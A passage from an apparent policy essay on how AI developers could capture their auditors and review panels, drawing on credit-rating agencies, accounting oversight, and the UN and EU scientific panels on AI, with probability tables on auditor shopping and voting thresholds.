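| 3 | 49% | 0.8% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 59% |
| 9 | 87% | under 0.001% | 39% |

If half of all models are unsafe, approval from a lone auditor lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 50% to 18%. When the developer can try nine auditors, approval lowers it only to 46%.

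If the public knows that two auditors refused a model before a third approved it, people can infer a 93% chance that the model is unsafe. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached would therefore remove most of the benefit of shopping for an auditor.

Illinois developers must publish the report of the auditor they hire, so they can't simply hide an unfavorable one. They could still talk to several firms about methods before hiring and choose the one that seemed least demanding. The law doesn't require them to name the other firms.

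### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example for auditor markets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to grade them. The top grade, AAA, meant investors were very unlikely to lose money. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the market. According to Scholl, if an employee at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor.

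*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied ratings of companies and their bonds while Fitch was growing into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else about the markets where it grew could explain part of the change. Still, the study is close to a direct test of adding another auditor to choose from.

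Evidence on the securities at the centre of the crisis is more mixed. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at collateralised debt obligations, which bundle other debts and pay some investors before others. Those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. We would expect this if issuers approached several agencies and used only the most generous rating.

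Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches of collateralized debt obligations defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. Rating shopping alone can't explain this, because an issuer with two AAA ratings had satisfied both agencies. The paper also found that agencies raised ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, in which each agency relaxes its standards to keep issuers from leaving.

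One study measures downgrades and the other measures defaults, and neither could assign ratings at random. Together they suggest that a second firm's approval may add little if both firms compete for the same client's business. The agencies also made similar assumptions about house prices, so there were fewer independent judgments than agencies.

In 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities, whether or not the issuer hired them. The agreement was aimed at ratings shopping, since an agency that gave an unwelcome first opinion could previously go unpaid. AI auditors could adopt the same rule, charging for each assessment they start and keeping a public record of it.

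### Would a licence keep auditors strict?

Scholl thinks the threat of losing a licence won't work, because an auditor loses business at once if she is strict, while the penalty for leniency may come a decade later or never. He mentions that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years if she is lenient. She stands to lose $50 million by being strict. If there is a 10% chance that her leniency will later be discovered, the penalty must exceed $500 million to outweigh that loss. Ordinary fines are far smaller. Losing her licence might be a large enough penalty, but only if she would lose the fees of at least ten such clients. An auditor who depends on one developer would lose much less with her licence.

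This is a reason to prefer a few large auditors to many small ones, but governments may be reluctant to close a large one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, leaving the market with one fewer large firm, and Scholl says governments have since deliberately avoided putting others out of business. Revoking one licence could remove a third of a country's audit capacity if it had three auditors, but about a twelfth if it had 12 of equal size.

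Neither Fathom nor Hadfield and Clark are known to have replied to Scholl directly, but their proposals contain part of an answer. A licensing authority can measure results and act against a lenient auditor before a disaster exposes it. Hadfield and Clark would also require developers to have a regulator, so a developer couldn't avoid strict ones by hiring none. Competition could produce better tests than a government would devise alone. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, adds that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that the facts about vaccine safety didn't protect vaccines from politics.

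Measuring results is the weak point. An authority can count car accidents, but it may have no way to count catastrophes that an AI model nearly caused. If it can't tell a careful auditor from a lucky one, it has little basis for taking away a licence. The simulated auditor market in an earlier section also needed a government that could detect most failures.

Scholl accepts that assigning auditors at random would help stop developers from shopping for lenient ones, but objects that it would destroy the competition meant to improve testing. This objection seems too strong. A government could recheck a sample of each auditor's work and give those who did well a better chance of being assigned future audits. Auditors would then compete to find flaws that a second reviewer confirmed, and a developer couldn't punish them by switching to another auditor. Random assignment was one of a set of reforms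 that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful.

### Adding a second signature

Requiring two signatures helps much less if the developer chooses both auditors. The table shows the chance that an unsafe model gets enough signatures in the same market of nine honest auditors, each with a 20% chance of approving it.

| Signatures required | Developer tries all nine auditors | Government draws the auditors by lot |
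| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | 20% |
| 2 | 56% | 4% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.8% |

A developer that can shop around for auditors is more likely to get an unsafe model approved, even if it needs three signatures, than a developer that needs one signature from an auditor chosen at random. Two auditors chosen at random would both approve a safe model 81% of the time, so a government would also need a way to settle disagreements, such as further tests.

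France already requires two audit firms for companies that publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole corporate group. The usual argument for joint audits is that two firms know more than one and cost more to bribe. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) challenge this argument in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their model, pairing a big firm with a small one can make an audit worse, because one firm relies on the other's work and the pair gathers less precise evidence. An AI law that required two auditors to sign off could avoid some of this problem by making each one run its own tests and report the results before seeing the other's.

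### The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular number of auditors. Besides the limits on auditor shopping and job moves mentioned earlier, they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills an audit needs. A consortium brings in more expertise, but it adds protection against capture only if its members can publish separately.

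Brundage and colleagues also propose labeling each audit with one of four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. The labels would make it harder for developers to shop for a shallow audit, since they would have to disclose that it was shallow. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, as might happen after a company changes a model.

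Companies would be allowed to correct factual errors in a draft report but not to influence its conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which the Illinois law doesn't guarantee.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under standards approved by the government. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms.

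That board's history includes a case of capture through jobs. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One board employee passed on information while looking for a job at KPMG. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. A few employees with the right information were enough, so KPMG didn't need to win over the board's members. A similar board for AI would need to limit job moves for its staff as well as its leaders.

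### The UN's panel of forty

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The panel can't approve or block a model. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, which helps keep the effective number high, though members from different institutions can still have the same funders.

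In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The report names the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests, although the resolution that created the panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

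Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel's report relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. A company could then influence all 40 members without approaching any of them, as the developer could with its pass-or-fail report in an earlier model.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, but they argue that outsiders have no way to check. Tucker's co-author Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she presumably isn't hostile to the idea. The panel is not known to have responded publicly to the criticism.

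The most important complaint about a panel of this size may be how its members reach agreement. The report presents a broad consensus and says that "no member endorses every point", but readers can't see who disagreed or about what. It is also unclear how much agreement counts as consensus.

If one objection is enough to remove a warning from the text, a larger panel is easier to silence. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of winning over each member, independently of the others. Its chance of winning over at least one is about 10% on a panel of five and 55% on a panel of 40. A unanimity rule makes it hard for a developer to obtain an approval by winning over members, but easy to block a warning that way. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing competing views where members disagree. This would solve the problem, because a lone objector could add her own view beside a warning but could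 not remove it.

Governments could influence the AI panel too. Its staff work within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own, and its reports are timed for a diplomatic meeting on AI. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They don't know whether the AI panel faces anything similar. They suggest funding the panel from a common pool, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and separating the scientists from the secretariat.

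### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a scientific panel with closer ties to enforcement. Under the European Commission's rules, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission chooses them for their expertise after an open call. Members must be independent of every AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests.

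| | UN panel | EU panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 40 | Up to 60 |
| Chosen by | Secretary-General's shortlist, then General Assembly | European Commission |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Conflicts of interest | Members must disclose them, but the first report has no individual declarations | Independence from AI providers and public declarations |
| Powers | Publishes assessments | Advises regulators and can alert them to a dangerous model |

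The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission, but not the panel, can then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

A high voting threshold would help a developer prevent an alert about a dangerous model. If an alert needs a simple majority of a 60-member panel, or 31 votes, the developer can stop it by persuading 30 members to vote no or abstain, and fewer if some already doubt the evidence. If any ten members could send an alert, the developer would have to keep at least 51 from supporting it. The AI Act doesn't set a threshold and leaves the procedure to separate Commission rules. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but the AI Office checks an alert before acting on it, so one mistaken alert needn't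 take a safe model off the market.

The panel also depends on the Commission, which chooses and reappoints its members and decides what to do about their alerts. If a developer won over the officials who make these decisions, the other protections would matter much less. Limiting members to a single term would remove one reason for them to please the Commission.

### Counting capture in the news

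In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues made one of the few attempts to count cases of AI companies influencing their regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying and the movement of officials into industry jobs. They then marked every instance they found in 100 news articles, using 25 to test the list and 75 from Reuters to see how often each mechanism appeared.

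They counted 249 instances, about 2.5 per article. The most common categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

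This idea of capture is broader than influence over a review panel. A company that breaks copyright law, for instance, hasn't necessarily influenced any reviewer. The count also depends on news coverage, so a well-known lobbying campaign can appear in several articles while a quiet offer to an auditor appears in none. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure the extent of capture.

Their data also don't test panel size, because each observation is a mechanism in a news article, not a review body with a known number of members. A test would need a list of panels of different sizes, including ones that got no news coverage, and a way to tell which had been captured.
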